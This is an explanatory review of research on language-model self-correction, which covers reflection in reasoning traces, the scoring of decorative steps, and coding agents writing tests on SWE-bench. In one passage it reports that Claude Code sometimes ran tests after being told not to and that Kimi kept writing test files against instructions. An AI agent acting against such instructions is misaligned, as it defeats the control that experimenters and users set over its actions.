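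To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning texts, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. That figure slightly overstates the improvement. On the grade-school problems, accuracy after an error in the model's own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but the gap also narrowed because accuracy after an error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Still, the rise from 1.9% is large, and over 98% of the training texts were not about mathematics, so the model had apparently learned a general habit of correction.

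In a further experiment, Tsui computed the average difference between the model's internal activations for the two positions and subtracted it while the model processed an error in its own reply. At a moderate strength, this raised the same Llama model's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of equal size had no effect. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to trigger correction in a different way.

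All of these results concern errors that an experimenter inserted. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they could have caught at least that share in their own replies but didn't. For the other 90% or so, the experiment doesn't show whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge or had it and didn't use it. The blind-spot formula is useless here because the errors were chosen from those the models had failed to correct in their own replies.

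A model can easily recognise an inserted error such as 1 + 1 = 3, which it would never write itself, but a model that misunderstood a problem will probably misunderstand it again during the review. Much of the failure on inserted errors happens because the model doesn't start a review. For natural errors, the larger problem may well be that the model lacks the ability to find them, at least in models of this size. If so, a prompt that only triggers a review would catch few of them.

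### Newer models gain where they can verify the answer

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), reviewing answers without outside information raised scores, pooled across models, on every benchmark. The study tested five models or model families, including Gemini Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The broad conclusion of 2023, that such a review makes reasoning worse, is out of date.

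The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability problems, where the model must assign true or false to a set of variables so that every condition in a list holds. Finding such an assignment is hard, but checking one only requires plugging in the values. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no correct answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

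The results were very different on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Haiku 4.5 initially answered 11.0% of them correctly. On review, it corrected its answers to another 11.0% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5%, abandoning about 77% of its initially right answers. Its score still rose by 2.5 points because it had so few right answers to lose, though the gain was not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that models can't judge whether their answers are correct still fits cases like this one. Across the subtasks of another benchmark, the average gain tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

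Open models show the same unevenness. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) examined 29 of them on three tests, and accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. OLMo-3-7B had to decide whether to keep or change its answers to 1,319 grade-school problems, and its review neither corrected any wrong answers nor spoiled any right ones. It had solved 533 of the problems but explicitly voted to keep 869 answers, so at least 336 of those it kept were wrong. In another 432 cases it gave no clear verdict, and the program kept the answer by default. The short limit of 256 tokens may have contributed to this result.

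Large gains also require careful interpretation. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% after review on the same problems, but Yang and colleagues had measured 71.0% for the similar Llama3-8B-Instruct without any review. The low starting score suggests that the set-up made the first answer worse and the review only partly made up for it. Stav and colleagues also compare review with a single answer, not with a vote among several, so the objection about extra computation still applies.

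Strong models usually gain less from checking their own answers, partly because their remaining errors may be harder to see. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a higher share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors are deeper. Phi-4-reasoning-plus initially solved 1,220 of Zhang's 1,319 grade-school problems, then corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right answers to wrong ones.

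One remedy is to revise only doubtful answers. On yes-or-no reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer. It rose to 86.0% when a small classifier, trained on features of the first answer, selected which answers to revise. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. On another test, the classifier selected no answers for revision, so the model missed a gain of 27.6 points.

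### Reviews of open-ended work

Most of these tests have a single correct answer. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, instead asked eight leading models of the time to write trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed one correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and could not copy a published test item. Three of the eight models also graded all the results, and their grades agreed moderately with those of human judges. Each model then critiqued its own failed questions and tried again.

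The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But as in the early studies with an answer key, the models revised only work that had failed, so the score could not fall. If each failed question had been given another 23% chance of success, the share would have reached about 41%. This estimate is probably a little high, because failures were more common in the harder conditions. The same calculation for each type of task predicts 31% when the models had to invent questions and 49% when they could adapt existing riddles. They did slightly worse than predicted on the first, at 28%, and better on the second, at 60%.

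Second attempts that failed did so for the same reason as the first attempt in 85.4% of cases. Chance alone would have produced a rate of 74.7%, about 11 points lower, because a few kinds of failure were very common. A plain request to replace the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written critique, and models with reasoning training gained no more than the others. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the extra attempt, and little of it from the critique.

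An experiment with data agents reached a similar result. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 prepare raw files for analysis. The files contained traps such as inconsistent units or silently missing data. A program then led the same model through four stages: it planned the task, did the work, verified the result, and either retried or called for a human. The average score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. By reading the records of the runs, Chen and Arifuzzaman divided the gain of 0.181 among its apparent causes:

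| Apparent cause | Change in score | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Planning before the work | +0.103 | 57% |
| Accepting answers in a slightly wrong format | +0.087 | 48% |
| Verification and retry | +0.011 | 6% |
| Tasks that got worse | −0.019 | −10% |

The format figure is uncertain because Chen and Arifuzzaman could re-score only about 30% of the original runs that had failed on format. They also didn't remove the stages one at a time. Good planning leaves fewer errors to find, so the small share for verification doesn't show how much it would have added without a plan. The verification stage was also poorly equipped to find errors, because it read the submitted answer and the result of a format check but ran no tests on the data. They suggest giving it the results of simple tests on the files that the agent produced.

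## Do the rechecks in a model's reasoning change its answer?

Reasoning models recheck their work without being asked, often several times in one run. Counting words that signal a recheck, such as "wait", is a poor way to count rechecks. In an experiment in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), banning these words removed them completely, but the models kept reflecting in other terms. Asking a model to avoid them sometimes made "wait" more frequent. It is more informative to record every answer the model reaches while it reasons and see whether the answer changes.

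### Most rechecks repeat the answer

Kang and colleagues studied this in eight open models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 runs per model. A second language model read the reasoning line by line and marked each line that stated an answer, or a value from which the answer follows in one trivial step. A program then compared the marked answers with the correct one. The researchers counted everything after the first marked answer as reflection. To test the method, people checked 426 of the marked answers and accepted about 94%.

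For every model, over 90% of these reflections confirmed the model's earlier answer. Usually, less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection took 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Models also recheck intermediate results. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to sort reflective steps into "rethinks", which change the approach to the problem, and "rechecks", which go over a result the model already has. In Qwen3-8B's reasoning, about 40–58% of the reflective steps were rechecks, and some 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

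Both studies found more reflection on easier problems, where there was less need for it. Qwen3-8B stated an answer 6.9 times per run on MATH500, a fairly easy set of problems, but only 4.3 times on the 2024 AIME, a hard contest. In the four models that Long and colleagues examined, reflective steps made up a larger share of the reasoning on MATH500 than on the other problem sets.

A model may recheck a right answer because it conflicts with the model's first guess. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made models answer each question 64 times without reasoning and treated those answers as the first guess. A model's reasoning was at least 21% longer when these guesses were further from the answer it later reached by reasoning. But on the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 solved only 3.3% of the problems by guessing and 76.7% by reasoning, so a conflict with its guess was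 little evidence of an error.

To test whether the hunch causes the rechecks, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the input as soon as a 14-billion-parameter model reached its first answer, so that the model could see only its own reasoning. It wrote 31–53% less after that point, and its accuracy largely held.

### Rare corrections can repair many errors

The share of rechecks that correct an error depends on how often a model repeats itself as well as on how well it checks. In one run on each of the 500 problems in MATH500, Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong on 39 problems and its final answer on 13, so rechecking corrected 26 more answers than it spoiled. The model stated an average of 6.94 answers per run, which comes to about 2,970 rechecks if each answer after the first counts as one. The net gain of 26 is equal to under 1% of those rechecks but two-thirds of the 39 initial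 errors.

Kang and colleagues give the accuracy of first and final answers for every model, so the same calculation is possible for all of them:

net repair rate = (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (100% − first accuracy)

The rate subtracts spoiled answers from repaired ones, so it is a lower limit on the net-gain formula's *d*·*r*, the share of wrong answers that a check corrects.

| Problems | Qwen3-8B, first answer right | Qwen3-8B, final answer right | Net repair rate | Range across the eight models |
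|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 29% to 67% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 12% to 28% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | −29% to 18% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 2% to 10% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | −3% to 9% |
| Average of the five | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 7% to 19% |

Reflection corrected a good part of the errors on MATH500 but almost none on the 2024 AIME, where Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong in about 176 of 960 runs and reflection corrected a net of about four. This is probably because a wrong answer to an easy problem is often a slip that the model can detect on a second pass, while on a contest problem it may have no way to find the right answer. The AMC figures vary so much because there were few errors to correct. The model with the −29% rate had only about 24 wrong first answers.

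*REIN* (2026) trains a model to reflect on a draft and to abstain when it is unsure. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 right drafts wrong (0.9%). The net gain of 60 right answers raised accuracy by 1.9 points. The net repair rate is 8%, near the bottom of the range for the eight mathematics models.

Some of the apparent repairs on MATH500 may be marking errors. If an intermediate value was mistakenly marked as an answer, the right answer that followed would look like a correction. People rejected about 6% of the marked answers they checked, and only 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers were wrong.

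In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined only the checks that models make after producing an initial answer, and found that these corrected almost no errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers this way, but only by fixing their format. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little that could have exposed an error.

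The same models could do much better with guidance. Chen and colleagues took 62 runs in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut each one off after that answer. They gave the models instructions and examples for reviewing their work more fully by looking for the cause of a failure, considering what would have happened under a different choice, and adjusting their strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers.

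The test included only wrong answers, as did the early experiments on requested reviews, so the review could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Asking a model to find the cause of a failure also hints that its answer was wrong, and a second attempt would probably have solved some of the problems even without a review. Still, the models had not corrected any of these answers on their own, so their usual double-check did not use all of their ability. Chen and colleagues also report that a newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitors itself more effectively.

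### What happens without the rechecks

Removing the rechecks and comparing the results tests their value more directly than counting does. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first answer in Qwen3-8B's reasoning and end the reasoning there. This reduced token use by 29.9%, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH500, the share of wrong answers rose from 2.6% to 5.6%.

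A less strict version used a second small model to predict, from the problem alone, whether reflection would help. When it predicted that reflection would help, Qwen3-8B could continue until its third answer. This version reduced the loss in accuracy to 2.9 points, but it also saved fewer tokens (24.5%).

Always stopping at the first answer lowered scores by an average of 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that reflection appeared to add. But on the 2024 AIME, stopping early lowered the score by 4.2 points, although reflection had appeared to add only 0.4. Perhaps the detector sometimes stopped a run before the model had properly reached an answer, in which case the experiment would have removed some of the original reasoning along with the rechecks.

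Long and colleagues suppressed the rechecks but left the rest of the reasoning in place. Whenever a model began a recheck, their program inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking and that the model should proceed. This shortened the reasoning by 11–13% on average and lowered the average accuracy of three models by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The rechecks therefore improved accuracy somewhat, even though the great majority confirmed what the model already had.

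Most of the loss disappeared when the program was more selective. It compared each new recheck with 10,000 earlier ones and suppressed it only if more than 80% of the most similar ones had been unnecessary. Average accuracy then changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points, and the reasoning became about 8–9% shorter. According to the abstract of *Self-Verification Dilemma*, this selective method shortened the reasoning by up to 20.3%, but in the paper's results that figure comes from suppressing all rechecks. The selective method shortened it by at most 16.8%.

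Half-point differences between these averages may be due to chance, since two of the five test sets have only 30 problems each. But the results suggest that the mathematical context partly indicates which rechecks are worth making. A model that is as likely to recheck a routine derivative as a doubtful assumption is not using that information.

### Why more reflection accompanies better answers

Models that reflect at length are more accurate, even if most reflection changes nothing. The experiment in which Kang and colleagues trained models on shortened solutions offers an explanation. Training on solutions with more rechecks improved accuracy, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

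The longer solutions also taught the models to write an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per run. The same training text caused both the extra reflection and the better first answers, so anyone comparing the finished models would see reflection and accuracy rise together and might easily conclude that the reflection had improved the accuracy.

The longer solutions had this effect even though they left room for fewer problems. Both training sets had 28 million tokens, but the one with six answers per solution covered 3,405 problems, while the one with a single answer per solution covered 6,754.

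Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from reflection, and a 32-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 and 0.3. Training on more examples of successful correction didn't help either. Kang and colleagues built five training sets from the same 6,000 problems, and varied the share of solutions that changed from a wrong answer to a right one from 0% to 100%. For the Llama model they trained, the chance that a right answer followed a wrong one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9%, with no upward trend.

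Training can also have the opposite result. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) describes models that answer questions about videos. Reinforcement learning on outcomes turned the effect of their reflection from negative to positive, while the accuracy of their first answers stayed flat. The paper explains why a reward for the final answer can do this. With *ρ* for the share of wrong answers that reflection repairs (*d*·*r* in the net-gain formula) and *δ* for the share of right answers that it breaks (*f*·*b*),

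final accuracy = *ρ* + *a*(1 − *ρ* − *δ*)

An extra point of first-answer accuracy therefore adds only 1 − *ρ* − *δ* points to final accuracy. With the repair and damage rates from *REIN*, that is 0.88 points. If reflection repaired 60% of errors and broke 5% of right answers, it would be 0.35 points, because reflection would have repaired many of the errors that better first answers avoid. This may partly explain why the mathematics models, which repair few of their errors, gained mainly from better first answers.

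*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* examined over a million runs of small models and found that the model changed strategy mid-reasoning in about 6.3% of them. Those runs were generally less accurate. A model is more likely to change strategy when its first approach is failing, so this result does not show that changing strategy does harm.

### Does the answer depend on the check?

A model may write a sound check but not use it to reach its answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the True-Thinking Score in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* to measure how much a single step matters. They stop the reasoning just after the step, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability that the model gives to the answer from its full run. They then raise or lower the numbers in the step by 1, 2 or 3, or delete the step if it has no numbers, and measure the probability again.

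They make this comparison twice, first with the earlier reasoning intact and then with its numbers altered too:

necessity = P(answer, earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer, earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(answer, earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer, earlier steps altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Necessity is high if the model needs the step even when the rest of its reasoning is sound. Sufficiency is high if the step can lead the model to its answer when the earlier reasoning no longer does. The vertical bars remove any minus sign because the score measures how strongly a step affects the answer, whether the effect is good or bad.

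Suppose a model calculates 7 × 12 = 84 and then writes "Check: 84 / 12 = 7". The table gives invented probabilities of answering 84 for a model that uses the check and a model that ignores it.

| Earlier steps | Check | Model that uses the check | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.99 | 0.990 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.97 | 0.990 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.60 | 0.104 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.10 | 0.100 |

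For the first model, necessity is 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.50, so the check scores 0.26. For the second, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 0.004, so the check scores 0.002. Zhao and colleagues call steps with very little influence decorative, and use 0.005 as the threshold when they count them. The score needs both terms because necessity alone would put even the useful check close to zero, since the multiplication had already determined the answer.

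Decorative steps were common in all the large open models tested on the MATH problems. They made up nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's reasoning, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were verification steps. In one case, a smaller Nemotron model simplified a trigonometric expression and then redid the algebra as a check. Altering the numbers in that check changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in 100 billion.

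The score does identify steps that a model can do without. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning and asked for the answer again, accuracy stayed close to its original level, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy.

### Checks that the model ignores

Low scores matter most when the earlier reasoning is wrong and the check is right. Zhao and colleagues created such cases by altering the numbers in the earlier steps and leaving a correct verification in place. Sometimes the model followed the verification and recovered the right answer. Other times it gave the wrong answer that the altered steps led to, even though the correct working came right after them.

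They then tried to make the model use the checks it had ignored. They took the average difference in the model's internal activations between high-scoring steps and steps with a score of zero, and added it to the activations while the model processed the verification. When they did this at the most effective layer, the model gave the right answer in about 51% of the cases.

This suggests that the model could have used many of these checks. But every case started with a wrong answer, so accuracy could only rise. In a related test, where an altered step had led the model to a wrong answer, random changes of the same size also corrected 21% to 77% of these answers. Some of the recovery may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from making it attend to the check.

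### Why a sound check can score low

A check that confirms a right answer should often have little influence on the final answer. If the model has correctly calculated that 7 × 12 = 84, it should keep that answer even if someone changes the check to "86 / 12 = 5". A low necessity score is then a sign of good judgment by the model. A sound check can also have a low sufficiency score, because a sentence such as "this satisfies both conditions" does not contain the information needed to restore an answer once the earlier numbers have changed.

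More fundamentally, the experiment can't show whether a check would have responded differently to wrong work, because it reuses the text of the check that the model wrote for its original work. If the model had really calculated 7 × 12 = 86, it would have written a new check, found that 86 / 12 is not 7, and perhaps gone back to the multiplication. The score measures only whether the answer depends on the text of the check, which is evidence about whether a verdict changes what happens next.

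A high score can also mislead. The check in the example contains the number 84, so a model whose earlier steps have been garbled might copy the answer from the check. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as approximate and best suited to mathematics, and present it as a way to find representative steps of each kind. The ignored verifications are stronger evidence about checks than the overall share of decorative steps, because in those cases the model needed the check and still did not use it.

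### Corrections before the first answer

Kang and colleagues counted only what follows the first answer, which leaves out most of the checking that models do. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split 1,260 runs from five models into small steps and labelled how each step relates to earlier ones, for example whether it derives from, verifies or contradicts them. Reasoning models checked a recent step 19.1 times per run on average and their final answer only 6.1 times.

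These local checks can improve the reasoning. When models explicitly corrected earlier steps, the share of those steps that were right rose from 64% to 84%, so the corrections reduced the number of wrong steps by a net 56%. The models used 20% of the corrected steps in reaching a right final answer, compared with 5% of the originals.

This is consistent with the finding that 85–95% of rechecks are confirmatory, because the improvement from 64% to 84% concerns only checks that led to an explicit correction. If 5–15% of the 19.1 local checks in a run corrected something, each run would have about one to three corrections, enough to matter in a long calculation. But a detection rate can't be calculated from these figures, because they leave out errors that no check noticed. And if 64% of the original steps really were right, the models often corrected steps that did not need it.

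Many errors don't make the final answer wrong, even if the model never corrects them. Lee and colleagues traced the links from each wrong step to the final answer and found that only 14.4% of wrong steps led to a wrong answer. Another 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. The remaining 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still right. A sound correction to one step can therefore leave the answer unchanged.

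The comments that models make about their own work also give some indication of whether it is right. In mathematics and science, 78.1% of the steps that reasoning models commented on favorably were right, compared with 66.2% of those they were uncertain about and 45.6% of those they criticized. However, more than a fifth of the steps they approved were wrong.

Language models produced most of the labels behind these figures, so small differences are uncertain. The automatic labels for links between steps scored 0.65 out of 1 against human labels on a measure that penalises both missed and false links. Kou and colleagues found that using a language model as judge could reverse a trend in revision that human labels showed. Kang and colleagues' counts of right and wrong answers are less exposed to this problem, because a language model only located the answers and a program with fixed rules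 graded them.

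## Do coding agents solve more problems when they write tests?

A test runs the program, so it can give a model information that rereading the code can't. Tests should therefore be more likely than rechecks to catch errors. Most experiments on this question use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects.

### Where an agent's own tests come in

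The agent receives the text of an issue and a copy of the project's code. It searches for the relevant files and may write a short script that reproduces the bug. It then edits the code, runs it to check whether the bug is gone, revises if necessary and submits a patch. The benchmark applies the patch to a clean copy of the project and runs its own tests, some for the issue and some for behavior that worked before. The issue counts as solved only if all of these tests pass.

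While working on a patch, the agent can run the project's existing tests, which human developers wrote, or write temporary tests of its own. The temporary tests don't count toward the score, so they can raise it only by leading to a better patch.

### Test writing and success across models

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests*, Chen and colleagues analyzed 5,000 runs on these issues. In 3,000 of them, six models were given standard instructions, which recommend testing edge cases but let the model decide whether to write a test file. All the models used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model run shell commands.

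| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 solved 359 of the 500 issues and wrote test files for only 12, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 317 and wrote them for 488. A model can do well without writing test files, but the comparison doesn't show that writing tests lowered Kimi's score, because the two models differ in many other ways. Agents ran their test files more often on issues they failed to solve (6.45 times on average) than on those they solved (4.82), probably because hard issues take more attempts.

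By contrast, *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the same benchmark and found that those spending a larger share of their steps on validation tended to solve more issues, with a correlation of 0.50. Validation here includes running existing tests. However, one agent solved 78% of the issues with almost no validation. Such comparisons can easily mislead. In the same data, every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but when different agents tried the same task, the successful ones usually took more steps. Measuring what tests contribute requires changing the testing while keeping the model the same.

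### Asking the same model for more or fewer tests

In the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues told two models that often wrote no test files to write at least one per task, and told two models that frequently wrote them not to write any. The table compares each model with its own earlier runs on the same 500 issues.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where it switched as asked | Issues solved | Change in points (95% interval) | Input tokens |
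|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | 0.0 (−2.8 to +2.8) | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −1.0 (−3.4 to +1.4) | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −2.6 (−6.4 to +1.2) | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −1.8 (−5.8 to +2.2) | −32.9% |

None of the four changes in solved issues (0, −5, −13 and −9) is statistically significant. The decreases in token use for Kimi and DeepSeek are statistically significant, as is the increase for GPT-5.2, whose output also grew by 19.8%.

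With the new instruction, GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved, so its total did not change. The tests may have helped on some issues and hurt on others, but the differences could also be due to chance. A model often gets different results when it tries the same issue twice, and Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once per task.

Their counts allow a rough comparison. Across the four models, the result changed on 15.8% of the 1,363 tasks where the agent started or stopped writing tests as asked, and on 12.5% of the 625 tasks where it wrote tests both times or neither time. These groups contain different tasks, and the instructions changed for both. Still, many of the changes in results would probably have occurred without any change in testing.

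Tests may still help, since the experiment does not rule it out. Kimi's interval includes a loss of 6.4 points, or 32 issues, which would be large enough to matter to users. Both models that had to stop writing tests solved fewer issues, which is consistent with tests helping a little. DeepSeek solved 21 fewer of the 373 tasks where it stopped writing tests, but those tasks are not a fair sample because DeepSeek's own behavior determined which ones they were.

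Agents told not to write new test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code directly in the shell. Kimi also kept writing test files in about 30% of tasks despite the instruction. The earlier runs came from a public leaderboard, and for three of the four models they used an older version of mini-SWE-agent. Chen and colleagues therefore don't attribute the differences solely to the instructions.

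### Blocking test runs altogether

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, blocked most of these other routes. They gave agents 200 issues from two versions of SWE-bench, once letting them run code freely and once telling them not to run tests or project scripts. In the second condition, they also left out the software the projects need to run.

| Agent | Issues | Solved without execution | Solved with execution |
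|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 100 from SWE-bench Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 100 from SWE-bench Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | 100 from SWE-bench Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | 100 from SWE-bench Verified | 73 | 75 |

Agents solved an average of 1.25 points more issues with execution, which is not a significant difference. Of the 400 pairs of runs, 21 succeeded only with execution and 16 only without it. Claude Code sometimes ran tests when told not to, and got a usable result on more than a third of the issues, counted as an average per issue. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated its Verified runs with the test commands blocked, and it solved 63. Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens without execution.

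These samples are also small, and only one of the four comparisons was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than five points. The issues are public, so models may partly remember how developers fixed them, which would make tests look less useful than they are on new work.

The run records suggest that execution added so little because the detection rate in the net-gain formula was low for the errors that remained. In over half of all cases, the two agents made a single edit and never changed it, so many patches were either correct on the first try or wrong in a way that the agent's tests didn't reveal. When an agent failed to solve an issue in both conditions and ran tests after editing, at least one test run succeeded in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex.

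Lin and colleagues did not find that execution helped more with complicated bugs. On the 13 Verified issues whose official fix changed at least four separate places in the code, Claude Code solved six without execution and three with it. The sample is far too small to show that execution does harm.

### What the test files contained

Another reason may be that much of what agents call a test does not test anything. Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program, but only 8,796 assertions, in the files that five models wrote. They left out GPT-5.2 because it wrote too few files. More than 70% of each model's prints displayed a result, an intermediate value or part of an object. Others reported an error or the size of something.

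A printed value exposes a mistake only if the agent compares it with the right one, and the files do not show whether it did. Printing can also help an agent understand the code, for example by showing what a function returns for an empty list. An agent may write such a script before its first edit, when there is no work to check yet, and what it learns can help it write a better patch.

Lin and colleagues' data allow a partial test of whether running code helps agents find the source of a bug. If it does, agents should have edited the wrong files more often without it. On issues that Claude Code failed to solve in either condition, it edited at least one of the right files in 85.7% of cases with execution and 84.5% without. Execution made little difference to finding the right file, though it may help an agent understand the code in ways that this measure misses.

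In each model's files, 51.5–59.7% of assertions required one exact value, so these assertions were reliable only if the agent knew the correct result.

### Existing tests chosen for the issue

Human-written tests do not depend on that knowledge. A large project has thousands of them, however, and running them all took almost 24 minutes per issue on average in the experiments of Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* Their program, TestPrune, picks out a few:

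1. A language model reads the issue and names the functions that might be at fault.
2. The model chooses ten test files that seem relevant.
3. TestPrune runs the tests in these files, keeps those that pass on the unrepaired code, and records which lines of the suspected functions each one runs.
4. It selects the test that covers the most lines, then the one that covers the most of what is left, and so on until no test adds anything. Where several tests tie, it keeps up to three, or lets the model choose.

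The resulting set has about nine tests and takes 52 seconds to run. The researchers gave two agents a tool for running these tests and told them to use it at the start and after each candidate patch. With the tool, Trae Agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 351 of 500 issues, up from 325. SWE-agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, solved 186 of 300, up from 170. Both gains are statistically significant.

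On one Django issue, an existing test for empty directories caught an error in Trae Agent's first patch. The agent read the error message, changed the patch and solved the issue, which it had failed to solve without TestPrune.

These tests differ from the agents' own mainly in who decided the expected result. The developers decided what should happen with an empty directory before anyone reported the issue, so the agent's misunderstanding of the issue could not affect the test. However, TestPrune keeps only tests that pass on the faulty code, so they can detect damage to behavior that used to work but not the reported bug itself. Trae Agent failed on 17 issues that it had previously solved, and SWE-agent failed on 8, mainly because the selected tests missed the faulty behavior and the agent stopped as soon as they passed.

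Not all of the gain comes from catching errors. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that tests can also add information about the task, computation, or a way to choose between candidates. In another Django issue, the name of an existing test led SWE-agent to the right function before it had edited anything. Extra computation probably does not explain the gain, because the average cost of a run fell by 8% for Trae Agent and 23% for SWE-agent.

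Tests that a model writes can also help. Agentless, a fixed program rather than an agent, generates 40 candidate patches and uses tests to choose one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 254 of the 500 issues using its usual tests and 260 using TestPrune's selection of existing tests. Adding tests from Otter, a program that has a model write tests to reproduce the issue, raised the total to 278. Choosing among 40 patches with an imperfect test is easier than using it to repair a single patch, because one of the 40 may already be correct.

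### Instructions to test and knowledge of what to expect

Telling an agent to test more does not tell it which existing tests are relevant to its change. In *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026), a small model told to write tests before changing the code solved 31 of 100 issues, the same number as without that instruction. The share of existing tests that its patches broke rose from 6.08% to 9.94%. When the researchers also gave it a list of the existing tests related to each file, the share fell to 1.82%, though the model solved only 29 issues. These percentages depend heavily on a few patches that broke many tests. One patch accounts for 322 of the 562 tests broken without the instruction, and another for 352 of the 799 broken with the instruction alone. In all three conditions, 30–33% of patches broke at least one test.

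*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes DeskCheck, a system in which a newer model, MiniMax-M3, reasons through the code at several stages of a repair. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it solved 68% of the issues when it reasoned about the inputs and expected outputs before writing and running tests, and 61% when it wrote and ran tests without that reasoning. Because the agent wrote and ran tests in both versions, the gain came from the reasoning.

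Another remedy is to check whether a test's result depends on the patch. The best procedure in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* runs each test with the patch and again without it, and doesn't count tests that pass both times. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this procedure solved 264 of 500 issues. Eight separate attempts solved 234 and took about twice as many steps. The procedure also steered the agent towards different places and methods of repair, so the gain did not come from the tests alone.

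### Stronger agents and longer tasks

A typical SWE-bench issue needs a small patch, and a strong model may get it right without testing. Longer work leaves more room for errors. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine current models 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests with two to four hours for each request. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5% of the chains. On the same request, a model's successful and failed attempts took about the same time, so time does not explain the difference.

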